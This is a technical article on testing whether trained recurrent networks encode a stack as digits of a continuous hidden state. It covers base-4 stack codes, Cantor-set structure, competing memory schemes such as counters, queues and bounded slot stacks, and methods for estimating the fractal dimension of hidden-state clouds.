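# How to tell whether a trained recurrent network stores a stack as digits of a continuous state

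## How one number can hold a stack

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps what it retains of the sequence in its hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers. Such a list can hold any amount of text if its numbers have enough digits. In the early 1990s, theorists worked out how a network's ordinary arithmetic could use those digits as a stack, the last-in, first-out store that computers use to keep track of nested structure. The theorists chose their networks' weights by hand. Trained networks often handle nested strings too, up to a point, but their outputs alone rarely show whether they store a stack in digits or use a simpler method. The tests that might distinguish the two depend on the details of how digits can encode a stack.

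### One map for each symbol

A recurrent network computes its new hidden state h_t from only the previous hidden state h_{t-1} and the current input symbol x_t. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) write this update rule as h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*. Usually f takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero).

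If the alphabet is finite, f splits into one map for each symbol. Fixing x_t at the letter a gives a map F_a from hidden states to hidden states. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, treat their two-letter networks this way. F_a and F_b describe the whole machine, which reads the string aab by applying F_a twice and then F_b. The maps don't change after training, so the string alone determines the path through the state space. We can therefore find out how a network stores a stack by studying what these maps do.

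A machine can only push a new symbol onto the top of a stack, pop (remove) the top symbol, read the top symbol, or check whether the stack is empty. A finite control unit with one stack is a pushdown automaton, and pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages.

### Languages that need a stack, and languages that need a count

Four languages do most of the work in this field, and they differ in how much memory they call for.

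The language a^n b^n contains the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. One-bracket Dyck is the set of balanced strings over a single type of bracket, such as (()()), so an opening bracket can follow a closing one. Bodén and Blair point out that a stack with only one kind of symbol is enough for both languages, and such a stack stores only its height. *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks* (Tabor, 2000) describes a single-unit counter for one-bracket Dyck, due to Jordan Pollack. The unit starts at 1, halves its value at every opening bracket and doubles it at every closing one. With n brackets open the value is 1/2^n, so the unit has a continuous state and unbounded memory but stores only a count.

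Two-bracket Dyck adds a second type of bracket. The string ({}) belongs to it and ({)} does not, though both contain the same symbols. With d brackets open there are 2^d possible stacks, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so a correct network needs 2^d distinguishable states at that depth, while a counter has only one. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, call this language "in some sense the 'hardest'" of the context-free languages. Their reason is a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger that every context-free language can be obtained by taking the strings of some Dyck language that a finite automaton accepts and relabelling their symbols. Dyck languages with more bracket types reduce in turn to the one with two.

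In a mirror language, a sequence of opening symbols is followed by their matching partners in reverse order, as in (({})), so all the pushes come first. The opening symbols can appear in any order, so the network must remember that order as well as how many of each there were. Some experiments have used a restricted version, a^n b^m B^m A^n, in which the a's always precede the b's. Because that order is fixed, two counters are enough, one for each letter.

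### The code of Siegelmann and Sontag

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, store a stack of 0s and 1s as a fraction written in base 4. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1, a stored 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack is the first digit after the point. If s_1 is the top symbol, s_2 the one below it, and so on down to s_k, the stack is the number

z = (2s_1 + 1)/4 + (2s_2 + 1)/4^2 + ... + (2s_k + 1)/4^k,

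and the empty stack is 0. To push a symbol s, divide by 4, which moves every digit one place to the right, and write the new digit in the place this opens:

push: z becomes z/4 + s/2 + 1/4.

To pop, multiply by 4, which brings the leading digit in front of the point, and subtract it:

pop: z becomes 4z − 2s − 1, where s is the top symbol.

The network reads the top symbol with a threshold. Its units apply the function σ, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The value σ(4z − 2) is 1 if the top symbol is 1 and 0 if it is 0. Similarly, σ(4z) is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

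Take the string (({})), and let a round bracket stand for the symbol 1 and a curly one for 0.

| Symbol read | Operation | Stack, top first | Base-4 digits | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | start | empty | 0 | 0 |
| ( | push 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3/4 |
| ( | push 1 | 1 1 | 0.33 | 15/16 |
| { | push 0 | 0 1 1 | 0.133 | 31/64 |
| } | pop 0 | 1 1 | 0.33 | 15/16 |
| ) | pop 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3/4 |
| ) | pop 1 | empty | 0 | 0 |

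The third push, for instance, takes 15/16 to 15/64 + 1/4 = 31/64. Before the first pop, the network reads the top symbol by computing 4 × 31/64 − 2 = −1/16, which σ turns into 0. The curly bracket is therefore on top, and the pop gives 4 × 31/64 − 1 = 15/16. For the second pop, 4 × 15/16 − 2 = 7/4, which σ turns into 1, so the pop gives 15/4 − 3 = 3/4. The last pop gives 3 − 3 = 0. The pops retrace the states from the pushes because pop exactly undoes push. Substituting z/4 + s/2 + 1/4 into the pop formula gives z. The formulas don't depend on depth, so the same arithmetic would work at depth 3,000.

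For two-bracket Dyck, this yields one map for each input symbol. The opening brackets { and ( send z to z/4 + 1/4 and z/4 + 3/4, and the closing brackets } and ) send it to 4z − 1 and 4z − 3. A wrong closing bracket moves the state out of its range: after a single ( the state is 3/4, and a } then gives 2. But the error can disappear again. If { and ) come next, the state goes to 3/4 and then to 0, as if the string (}{) were balanced. Korsky and Berwick found this problem in a similar network of their own and added units that detect an illegal pop and keep a record of it until the string ends.

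### Why the reachable numbers have gaps

Siegelmann and Sontag remark that ordinary binary digits would not permit such simple stack operations. In binary, a stack holding a single 1 is 0.1, or one half. A stack with a 0 on top and a run of 1s underneath is 0.0111...1, which approaches one half as the run gets longer, so no threshold of limited steepness can separate the two at every depth. A stack of only 0s also has the same value as an empty one.

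When the stack is written in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, z lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if the top symbol is 0, and between 3/4 and 1 if it is 1. No stack produces a number between 1/2 and 3/4, the range where σ(4z − 2) rises from 0 to 1. The advantage of this code, according to Siegelmann (1993) in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, is that the network never has to distinguish two very close numbers to read the top. She extends it to n symbols by using base 2n and the odd digits, so three bracket types would need base 6 and the digits 1, 3 and 5.

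The second symbol splits each range again, so the top two symbols place a stack in one of four intervals: 5/16 to 6/16, 7/16 to 8/16, 13/16 to 14/16, or 15/16 to 1. The top k symbols pick one of 2^k intervals, each of length 1/4^k. Each further symbol halves the combined length of the intervals, so after ten symbols they cover less than a thousandth of the line. If the splitting goes on forever, the points that remain form a Cantor set, which has infinitely many points, contains no interval, and has gaps at every scale.

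Finite stacks are not strictly in the Cantor set. A stack of depth k sits at the left end of its interval, 1/(3 × 4^k) from the nearest point of the set. For the depth-3 stack in the example, that distance is 1/192. Siegelmann and Sontag are right to write "Cantor-like set", though the distance shrinks quickly with depth.

A fractal here is a set made of smaller copies of itself. Push 0 maps the whole Cantor set onto the part of it below 1/2, and push 1 maps the whole set onto the part above 3/4. The two push maps form an iterated function system (IFS), which is a finite set of maps on one space, applied one after another in any order. Each push map shrinks the distance between any two states to a quarter of its previous value, a contraction ratio of 1/4. If two stacks agree in their top k symbols, their states differ by less than 1/4^k, so symbols deep in the stack make only very small differences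 to the state. Each pop multiplies those differences by 4, so repeated pops make them large again. Bodén and Blair apply the term IFS to all the maps of a network, including those that stretch distances.

With only one symbol to push, the reachable states form a single sequence instead of branching. Pushing 0 repeatedly moves the state through 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 and so on toward 1/3, which it never reaches. Tabor counts this kind of sequence as a fractal too (he has Pollack's counter in mind), but it lacks the Cantor set's gaps within gaps, which a network that only counts doesn't need.

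Bodén and Blair note that other encodings with similar fractal properties would also work, and Tabor builds one in the plane. His network processes a grammar that needs three stack symbols. Its states lie on a Sierpinski triangle, which is made of three half-size copies of itself, so each push halves distances instead of quartering them. He argues for extra dimensions partly because a larger stack alphabet requires finer digits on a line, and more dimensions can remove that requirement.

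The wrong starting state can make different stacks indistinguishable. Tabor gives an example from a one-dimensional code of Cristopher Moore's, in which the wrong starting value gives the empty stack and the stacks 3, 33 and 333 the same state. The base-4 code has the same weakness. If it starts at 1 instead of 0, the push 1 operation leaves the state unchanged, since 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, and the state would stay the same however many round brackets were pushed.

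### What the construction proves

Two stacks can imitate the tape of a Turing machine, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the part to the right, so a network that can run two stacks can compute anything a computer can. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that for every function a Turing machine can compute, some finite network with rational weights computes it too, at most a constant factor more slowly. They estimated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, and Siegelmann reduced that number to 886 in her thesis.

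The hard part was letting the network choose between operations. A push multiplies the state by 1/4 and a pop multiplies it by 4, but a network's weights stay the same at every step. Pollack had conjectured that universality requires units that multiply their inputs together. Siegelmann and Sontag used addition instead. For example, to choose between popping the stack and leaving it alone, the network computes both results and adds a large negative number to the one it should discard. Applying σ then turns the discarded result into 0, so the sum of the two equals the result it should keep.

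Korsky and Berwick object that this network takes in the whole input before it begins to compute, which recurrent networks don't do in practice. Their network reads brackets one at a time and uses ReLU. For two bracket types, it encodes the stack as a base-5 number with the digits 2 and 4, and it needs two units to hold that number. The first unit computes the result of a push and the second the result of a pop, and the incoming bracket drives the unit that isn't needed below zero. The same stack contents can therefore appear at two places in the state space, in the first unit after a push and in the second after a pop. A trained network may split its code in a similar way, and a plot of a single unit would then miss half of it.

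All these proofs assume exact arithmetic. Korsky and Berwick prove that a network with a fixed number of bits per unit has finitely many states and is no more powerful than a finite automaton, so on a real computer the stack has a limited depth. The proofs also assume that somebody sets the weights. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, offers software that turns a description of a Turing machine into a working network of the Siegelmann and Sontag type without any training. Every weight in such a network has a known purpose. Bates warns that the weights of trained networks are not as easy to interpret, because the same function may be spread over units in a different order, at a different scale, and mixed together.

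The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it gives no reason to think that gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors on examples, will find them. Tabor leaves learning out of his analysis. Bodén and Blair, whose trained networks did develop stack-like dynamics on one-symbol languages, treat learning as a rather different problem from the existence proofs. Training strings have limited depth, so they never require a rule that works at unlimited depth. Even if a trained network finds such a code, there is no reason to expect it to use quarters and three-quarters. The base may be different, the maps may be curved, and the digits may lie along a slanted direction through dozens of units. But for the stack to work at every depth, the push maps for different symbols must send the state to separate regions however full the stack already is, and each pop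 map must undo its own push.

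## What counts as an analog stack, and what can pass for one

Separate regions for the pushes, and pops that undo them, make up most of a definition. The full version has five conditions, and it covers only the states that the network reaches by reading legal strings. Call the set of these states the code set C. Write P_s for the map that pushes the symbol s, Q_s for the map that pops it, and h_0 for the state of the empty stack. The network has an analog stack if:

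1. Different stacks have different states.
2. Each push map P_s shrinks C into a region of its own inside C. A gap of fixed size separates the regions of different symbols from one another and from h_0.
3. Each pop map undoes its push, so that Q_s(P_s(h)) = h for every h in C.
4. A simple readout, such as a threshold on a weighted sum of the units, gives the top symbol.
5. The same maps do all this at every depth.

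### Why each condition is there

If two stacks share a state, the network treats them alike from then on, because its next state depends only on the present state and the next symbol. It does no harm for one stack to have several states, as in Korsky and Berwick's network, provided that those states lead to the same outputs on every possible continuation. Wiles, Blair and Bodén call such states functionally equivalent in *Representation Beyond Finite States*.

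Nobody can check the first condition stack by stack, since there are infinitely many stacks, but it follows from the second and third, as Tabor proves in his paper on fractal encoding. If two different stacks had the same state, their top symbols would have to agree, because the regions for different symbols don't overlap. Undoing that push would leave two shorter stacks that still differ and still share a state. Repeating this would eventually produce either two stacks with different top symbols, which is impossible for the same reason, or an empty stack and a non-empty one with the same state. The second case is also impossible, because the empty stack's state, h_0, lies outside every push region. An experimenter therefore needs to examine only the maps and the starting state.

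In a network with tanh units, a push should shrink the distances between states, because all the states have to fit into a bounded box and infinitely many of them must crowd together somewhere. A ReLU network has no such limit and could store the stack as a whole number. With digits 1 and 2 in base 3, pushing s would send z to 3z + s, which stretches distances. But the top symbol would then be the last digit. The stacks with a 1 on top would be 1, 4, 7, 13 and so on, and those with a 2 on top would be 2, 5, 8, 14 and so on. The two groups alternate indefinitely, so no fixed number of thresholds can separate them.

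The shrinking doesn't have to be uniform, though. Tabor gives two push maps on the numbers between 0 and 1, (1 + √(1−x))/2 and (1 − √(1−x))/2, which send the interval into its upper and lower halves. They hold a two-symbol stack if the starting value is 1/2. Near x = 1 they stretch distances, so the points 0.98 and 0.99 end up about 0.02 apart. An experimenter who measured the contraction ratio only there would wrongly conclude that the code can't work. The code's weakness is that the two halves meet at 1/2, and deep stacks with different top symbols come arbitrarily close to that point. Tabor requires only that the regions not overlap. The second condition is stricter because a readout of limited steepness needs a gap between them.

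Tabor also worked out what happens when a pop only roughly undoes its push. Suppose a machine like Pollack's counter reads n opening brackets followed by closing ones. If an opening bracket divides the state by 4 and a closing one multiplies it by 2, the machine accepts twice as many closing brackets as opening ones. A small mismatch is harder to notice. If an opening bracket halves the state and a closing one multiplies it by 2.014, then by Tabor's formula the machine accepts k closing brackets, where k is the smallest whole number for which 2.014^k is at least 2^n. This k equals n, as it should, up to n = 100, but is one short at 101. The machine follows the same slightly wrong rule at every depth. Tabor (2003), in *Learning Exponential State-Growth Languages by Hill Climbing*, traced the remaining mistakes of his trained networks to pops that didn't exactly invert the pushes.

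The fourth condition matters because a network that predicts the next symbol must be able to tell which closing bracket is legal. Some other tasks don't require it, because in a bracket string the input determines which symbol to pop, so the update never has to depend on the top of the stack. Moore (1998), in *Dynamical recognizers*, calls stack machines of this kind obstinate because they use the stack only to check that the symbol to be popped is there. He makes the gaps in his code wide enough that a wrong pop moves the state to a distance of 2 or more from zero, where a second variable can record the mistake.

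The fifth condition excludes machines that satisfy the other four only up to some depth. Most other ways to imitate a stack break one of the first four conditions.

### Counters, suffix memories and queues

A counter fails the first condition when the stack can contain two kinds of symbol, because `({` and `{(` lead to the same state. It therefore accepts `({)}`. With a separate counter for each bracket type, the network can reject `(}` but still accepts `({)}`.

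A suffix memory records the most recent inputs, whether or not they have been popped. If it holds three inputs, it contains `}{}` after both `({}{}{}` and `{{}{}{}`, though the first string needs a round bracket next and the second may need a curly one. The memory fails because the unclosed bracket is too far back, even though neither string goes deeper than two. A window ten times as wide would fail in the same way on much longer strings of the same depth.

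*On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) shows that a bounded stack can act as a suffix memory if it pushes every input and discards its bottom symbol when full. When this memory is stored as digits, every input symbol, including closing brackets, has a push map that shrinks the states into its own region. The states therefore have gaps within gaps, as a stack's do, and untrained networks can show these gaps too. A suffix memory and a stack behave identically while the network reads only opening brackets, so hidden states collected from the first halves of mirror strings can't be used to distinguish them. They differ once the first closing bracket arrives, when the stack returns to an earlier state and the suffix memory moves to a new one.

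A queue gives back its oldest symbol first. That suits a copy language, in which the second half of the string repeats the first half in the same order. Moore stores a queue of 1s and 2s as a base-3 number q, together with a pointer r that equals 1/3^k when the queue holds k symbols. New symbols go on the far end of the number:

add s: q becomes q + rs/3, and r becomes r/3.

remove s from the front: q becomes 3q − s, and r becomes 3r.

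Adding 1 and then 2 to a queue takes q from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.12. A digit-shift stack would go from 0.1 to 0.21. Over all sequences up to a given length, the two codes use exactly the same set of numbers, so you can't identify the code from a plot of q or its fractal dimension, but you can from the maps that update q. Adding the same symbol to two equally long queues doesn't change the distance between their q values, and the region in which q lies depends on the oldest symbol, not the newest. Behaviour can also rule out a queue. Moore cites a proof that machines whose only memory is queues can't recognise palindromes with a marked centre in real time, so a network that closes nested brackets correctly at every depth isn't running a plain queue.

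### A stack with a fixed number of levels

The bounded-depth stack is much harder to exclude. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes one built by hand for Dyck-(k,m), a language with k types of bracket and never more than m open at once. Each level of the stack gets its own block of units, called a slot. The obvious design, which gives every possible stack its own unit, takes on the order of k^(m+1) units.

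In their simple recurrent network, the first slot always holds the top symbol. A push copies each slot into the next one down and writes the new symbol into the first, and a pop copies each slot into the one above. One weight matrix can't do both, so the network has one set of slots for the result of a push and another for the result of a pop, and it blanks out the unused set, as Korsky and Berwick's network does with its two units. With one unit per bracket type in each slot, this takes 2mk units for m slots and k bracket types.

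The second design uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose gates control what it writes, erases and outputs. The bottom of the stack stays in the first slot. A push opens the input gate only at the first free slot, and a pop uses the forget gate to clear the last filled one. Stored items don't have to move between slots, so mk units are enough.

A slot can be smaller if it stores its symbol in binary. With plain binary, though, one symbol's code may have a 1 everywhere that another's does, so a weighted sum at the readout can't reliably pick out the right symbol. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by also storing the opposite of every bit. The LSTM then needs 3m⌈log k⌉ − m units and the simple network 6m⌈log k⌉ − 2m, where the logarithm is base 2 and the brackets mean rounding up. For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, the LSTM formula gives 150 units, compared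 with 10^20 for the design with a unit for every stack.

No design can do much better. By the same count as for two-bracket Dyck, k bracket types at depth m require at least k^m states. A network of d units with p bits each has 2^(dp) states. Hence 2^(dp) ≥ k^m, or

dp ≥ m log k.

In both a slot code and a digit-shift code, the memory must grow in proportion to the depth times the logarithm of the number of bracket types. A slot code meets this bound by adding units at a fixed precision, while a digit-shift code adds precision to a fixed number of units, so the number of bits in use can't distinguish them. A compact memory also isn't a sign that the network has learned nesting, because Svete and colleagues show that the same compression works for suffix memories and for other bounded stacks that have no nested structure.

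Up to depth m, the simple network stores different stacks as different states, every push can be undone exactly, and the top symbol is always in the same slot. But it has no slot for symbol m + 1. Pushes also don't shrink distances, since two stacks that differ only in their bottom symbol stay equally far apart however many symbols cover it. An experimenter could use this to tell slots from digits, but a trained network may weaken its signals a little at every shift. Buried symbols then fade in slots just as they do in digits, until the slots run out.

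Regression can appear to find a digit-shift code in a network that stores its stack in slots. Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 number is a weighted sum of the stack's symbols plus a term for its height, so if slots hold the symbols, a weighted sum of the slot units reproduces that number exactly, down to level m. A direction in state space along which the states form a Cantor set is therefore good evidence that the network stores the stack, but no evidence that it stores it as digits.

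Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs, sized by their formula, on strings with 2 to 128 types of bracket and nesting depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million training symbols, the networks closed brackets with an error rate below 1 in 10,000 on test strings up to twice as long as any in training. In the larger languages, the training data included only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks can't have memorised a separate state for each. But the test strings were no deeper than the training strings, and these 2020 results fit a stack stored in slots as well as one stored as digits.

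### Two hard cases

A stack that stores only one kind of symbol is equivalent to a counter. Pollack's halving counter meets all five conditions. Its states 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on are all different, doubling undoes halving, a threshold at 3/4 detects the empty stack, the rule is the same at every height, and the requirement of separate regions for different symbols holds trivially because there is only one symbol. So it makes no sense to ask whether a network trained on a^n b^n has learned a stack or a counter, but one can still ask whether it follows one rule at every height or has a separate state for each height that occurred in training.

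*Fractal Analysis Illuminates the Form of Connectionist Structural Gradualness* (2013) points out that most of the earlier evidence for fractal codes in trained networks came from counting languages such as a^n b^n. A network trained on such a language may well have an analog stack by the definition above, but that is no reason to expect that it could hold two different symbols in order.

The other hard case is a code that never shrinks anything. For example, the state can be a point on a circle that each push rotates by an irrational fraction of a full turn. Repeated pushes never return the state to where it started, so every stack height has its own state, and a pop rotates the state back. (Moore uses an irrational rotation of the plane to build a one-letter language with no repeating pattern.) A circle isn't enough for two symbols, because rotations of a circle give the same result in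 either order, so ({ and {( would again share a state.

The result of rotating a sphere several times depends on the order of the rotations. Let ( rotate the sphere about a vertical axis by the angle whose cosine is 1/3, let { rotate it by the same angle about a horizontal axis, and let each closing bracket reverse its partner's rotation. A standard result in geometry is that no sequence of these four rotations returns the sphere to its original position unless the steps cancel in adjacent pairs. Different stacks therefore have different states at every depth, from almost any starting point on the sphere, without any contraction. The pops reverse the pushes exactly and don't magnify errors, unlike the pops of a digit-shift code.

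The top symbol is hard to read from the state. As stacks get deeper, the states with ( on top and the states with { on top both spread over the whole sphere, until every patch of the surface contains both kinds. At depth 20 there are about a million stacks, and neighbouring points are typically a few thousandths of the radius apart. No threshold or smooth readout of fixed complexity can separate the two kinds at every depth.

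A network with this code could still judge complete mirror strings, because a correct string brings the state back to its starting point, but it couldn't predict the next closing bracket. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish acceptors, which accept or reject a string at its end, from generators, which must determine at every step what may come next. The rotation code works in principle for an acceptor but fails for a generator. It preserves everything that was pushed, but it doesn't count as an analog stack here because it breaks the second and fourth conditions. Contraction isn't necessary for keeping stacks distinct, but in a bounded space it makes room for the gaps that let the top symbol be read.

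### Is any real network an analog stack?

One could object, based on Korsky and Berwick's theorem about fixed precision, that no physical network meets the fifth condition for an analog stack, because every physical network has finitely many states.

Wiles and colleagues accept the premise. They note that a computer with four gigabytes of memory is strictly a finite automaton with 2^(2^35) states, though it is more useful to think of it as a Turing machine that sometimes runs out of memory. They also cite proofs that a noisy network can't process languages like a^n b^n robustly. They reply by asking which description fits best. One network they discuss handled a^n b^n up to n = 49, which a finite automaton would need about 100 states to do. The alternative description needs only four eigenvectors (directions along which a map only stretches or shrinks) and the fact that one map shrinks the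 state at the same rate as the other stretches it. It also explains why the network could handle strings longer than those it was trained on, which a list of states doesn't.

The reply is reasonable, but Wiles and colleagues admit that simplicity depends on the framework of the description. Two people could therefore disagree about the same network.

A firmer answer comes from changing the precision and checking whether the failure depth changes with it. In a digit-shift code, the failure depth grows in proportion to the precision, while in a stack with m slots it stays just past m however many bits each unit has. At any one precision the two may behave identically, because when a digit-shift code runs out of digits, each new push rounds away the bottom symbol, which is exactly the overflow rule that Svete and colleagues give their bounded stacks.

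The counter that multiplies by 2.014 would not get past 101 even with more numerical precision, because the error is in its weights. But anyone who had measured its two multipliers on short strings could have predicted that limit. So the claim that a trained network has an analog stack should be a testable claim about a finite network: the five conditions hold to within some measured error at moderate depths, and this error and the numerical precision together predict the depth at which the network fails.

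Wiles and colleagues suggest, as another sign, that errors in an analog device become gradually more likely as strings get more complex, while a digital device fails all at once. This is weaker evidence because a digit-shift code that fails through rounding, with no noise, also fails at a definite depth, and noise in the units of a slot network can make its errors gradual.

The table lists what each candidate predicts for a network that reads nested strings with two bracket types. The bounded-depth stack needs the most care because it can match the analog stack in both the second and last columns if its limit m exceeds the depth of the deepest test string.

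| Candidate | Fractal dimension of the hidden-state cloud | Fitted push and pop maps | Lower precision | Strings deeper than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog stack | Above zero; 1/2 for the base-4 code | Each push shrinks the states into its own region, each pop undoes its push, and one fit serves all depths | Bottom symbols disappear first; failure depth falls in proportion to the bits removed | Works past the training depth, until precision or push-pop mismatch stops it |
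| Counter | Zero | Pops undo pushes, but different orders of symbols lead to the same state | A halving counter loses height; mistakes about order are there at any precision | Heights stay right; bracket types go wrong from depth 2 |
| Suffix memory | Can equal that of an analog stack | Closing brackets shrink the states too, and undo nothing | The window gets shorter | Fails when matching brackets are too far apart, even in shallow strings |
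| Queue code | Same as a stack with the same digits | Adding a symbol doesn't move the state to that symbol's region | Newest symbols disappear first | Fails on nested strings from depth 2; can continue on copied ones |
| Bounded-depth stack | Zero at fine scales; can look fractional at coarse ones if buried symbols fade | Pops undo pushes up to depth m; pushes need not shrink distances | Little change until the units can't keep their values apart; more bits never add depth | Fails just past m |
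| Rotation code | 2, as the states fill the sphere | Exact inverses with a contraction ratio of 1 and no separate regions | Deep stacks blur together, but pops don't magnify the error | Can't predict closing brackets in deep strings; may still accept complete ones |

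## Measuring the fractal dimension of hidden states

An analog stack for two or more symbols leaves gaps at every scale in the cloud of hidden states. Fractal dimension measures this pattern, and estimating it is one of the easiest tests to run because it requires only the states. But a network with random weights can have the same fractal dimension as one that stores a stack, so the result is easy to misread.

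### Three kinds of dimension

To find the box-counting dimension, divide the state space into boxes of side ε and count the boxes that contain at least one state. If this count, N(ε), grows in proportion to 1/ε^D as the boxes shrink, the dimension is D. As a formula,

D = lim log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε goes to 0.

Covering a line with boxes a tenth as wide takes ten times as many boxes, and covering a filled square takes a hundred times as many, so their dimensions are 1 and 2 respectively. The Cantor set of the base-4 code has a dimension between 0 and 1.

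The Hausdorff dimension is defined using covering sets that can differ in size. For a given exponent s, the total for a cover is the sum of its sets' diameters, each raised to the power s. As the maximum permitted diameter goes to zero, the smallest total over all covers goes to infinity if s is below the Hausdorff dimension and to zero if s is above it. The Hausdorff dimension is never larger than the box-counting dimension.

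The correlation dimension is computed from the distances between pairs of states. Let C(ε) be the fraction of all pairs that are closer together than ε. If C(ε) is proportional to ε^D for small ε, then D is the correlation dimension. It gives more weight to states that the network visits often, while the other two dimensions don't depend on frequency.

All three dimensions are equal for a self-similar set if its pieces don't overlap and the network visits them evenly, but the differences matter for stacks. Every string leaves a finite stack, and all finite stacks can be put in a numbered list. Any set that can be listed this way has Hausdorff dimension 0, because a set of diameter δ/2^n can cover its nth point, however small δ is. So the states themselves have Hausdorff dimension 0 for every kind of stack, and the Hausdorff dimension is useful only for the limiting Cantor set. Datseris, Kottlarz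 and colleagues (2021) reviewed numerical methods in *Estimating fractal dimensions* and report that none of the estimators they considered gives the Hausdorff dimension.

### What a stack predicts

Suppose a stack has k symbols and each push multiplies distances by r. The top n symbols then place a state in one of k^n pieces, each about r^n wide. Covering them takes about k^n boxes of side r^n, so

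D = log k^n / log(1/r^n) = log k / log(1/r).

The n cancels, so the dimension is the same at every scale. The base-4 code has k = 2 and r = 1/4, so its dimension is log 2 / log 4 = 1/2. Siegelmann's base-6 version for three symbols has dimension log 3 / log 6, or about 0.61. Tabor's triangle also holds three symbols but has r = 1/2, so its dimension is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.58.

If the pieces overlap, the formula gives only an upper limit. If the pushes have different ratios r_1 to r_k, D satisfies r_1^D + ... + r_k^D = 1. For example, ratios of 1/2 and 1/4 give a D of about 0.69.

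A stack with one symbol has k = 1, and since log 1 = 0, its dimension is 0. For Pollack's halving counter one can check this by counting. Boxes of side 1/2^n hold the values 1, 1/2, and so on down to 1/2^n one at a time, and a single further box holds all the smaller ones. The count is n + 2, which grows too slowly for any positive dimension. But the approach to zero is slow, as the number of occupied boxes shows:

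| Side of box | Base-4 stack, any depth | Base-4 stack, depth 3 at most | Halving counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1/16 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 1/64 | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| 1/256 | 31 | 15 | 10 |
| 1/1,024 | 63 | 15 | 12 |

The slope between successive rows falls from 0.61 to 0.51 for the unlimited stack and settles at 1/2. For the counter, it drops from 0.29 to 0.13 and keeps falling. Fitting a single line through the counter's five rows gives a dimension of about 0.2, which could make the counter look like a sparse fractal.

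A counter can have a dimension of exactly 1/2. One such counter starts at 1, and an opening bracket sends x to x/(1 + x), while a closing one sends x to x/(1 − x). Its states are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This push shrinks distances less and less as the stack grows, so the formula with a fixed r doesn't apply. The states crowd together so slowly that covering them takes about 2/√ε boxes, a number that grows at the same rate as for the base-4 stack. A box-counting dimension above zero therefore doesn't prove that a network stores more than a count.

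### From a cloud to a number

Random bracket strings are a poor source of states. Suppose each step opens a bracket with probability 0.4 and closes one with probability 0.6, except that an empty stack forces an opening. Only about 70 states in 10,000 then have a depth of ten, too few to cover the 1,024 possible stacks at that depth. An analog stack also keeps returning to the same few shallow states, so nearly 8% of all pairs of states coincide exactly. C(ε) therefore never drops below that level, and the correlation dimension is 0 even for a perfect base-4 code.

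It's better to pick stack contents uniformly at one large depth and write a string that produces each one, because uneven contents distort the result. If nine in ten pushes are of the same type, the correlation dimension of the base-4 code falls from 0.5 to 0.14, while the box-counting dimension stays at 0.5. The strings should also contain some closed pairs, since opening brackets alone can't distinguish a stack from a suffix memory.

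Datseris and colleagues rescale every coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before measuring the dimension. This doesn't change the true dimension, and it helps the numerical methods. But if a hidden unit barely varies, rescaling it will magnify its rounding errors to the size of a signal.

The logarithms of the scales should be evenly spaced. Datseris and colleagues use 16 scales. The smallest is e (about 2.7) times the shortest distance between two points, and the largest is the average width of the cloud divided by e. One counts either occupied boxes or close pairs at each scale, then plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the scale.

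On noise-free data of known dimension, Datseris and colleagues got more accurate results from pairs than from boxes, and the pairs gave useful lower limits with as few as 500 points. *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology* (2019) also reports that it was hard to find a general way of using boxes that worked for different examples and sample sizes. But when Datseris and colleagues rounded their data to two decimal places, the estimate from pairs fell well below the right value, while the estimate from boxes didn't change. Boxes may therefore be the safer choice for a network that runs at low precision.

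The dimension is the slope of the straight part of the plot, and choosing that part by eye can bias the estimate toward the value one hopes to find. Deshmukh, Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Towards automated extraction and characterization of scaling regions in dynamical systems*, fit a line between every sensible pair of endpoints, give more weight to long and accurate fits, and examine the distribution of slopes. A narrow peak indicates a real straight range. For the curve y = x², which has no straight range, they got a slope of 2.51 ± 0.63.

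They also tried the method on 100,000 points of a Sierpinski triangle, which has the same shape as Tabor's code for three stack symbols. The slope was 1.585 ± 0.020, matching the true value of 1.585. The plot had small regular wiggles because the triangle repeats itself at every halving. The straight range ran from box widths of about 0.19 down to about 0.004, on a triangle with sides of 1. That is fewer than six halvings, so even with 100,000 points on an ideal fractal, the method confirmed the structure of fewer than six stack levels.

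An automatic procedure can also find a slope where there is none. Datseris and colleagues warn that their procedure returns a straight range for any data, and a newer estimator in their review gave apparently significant low dimensions for stock-market prices. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) recommends always showing the plot and the range of the fit, and only then deciding whether a single number is useful. The range is always finite, so the slope describes the cloud only at those scales, not in the limit as the scale goes to zero. For a stack, it makes sense to convert the range into stack levels by dividing log(largest scale / smallest scale) by log(1/r).

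The depth of the test strings is the first of three limits on this range. Each level of the base-4 code spans a factor of 4 in scale, so if no string goes deeper than 3, the box count stops at 15, as in the table. A bounded-depth stack with three slots gives the same counts if a symbol's contribution to the state shrinks by a factor of 4 with each level it is buried. More data at depth 3 cannot distinguish the two, so the strings should go as deep as the network can handle.

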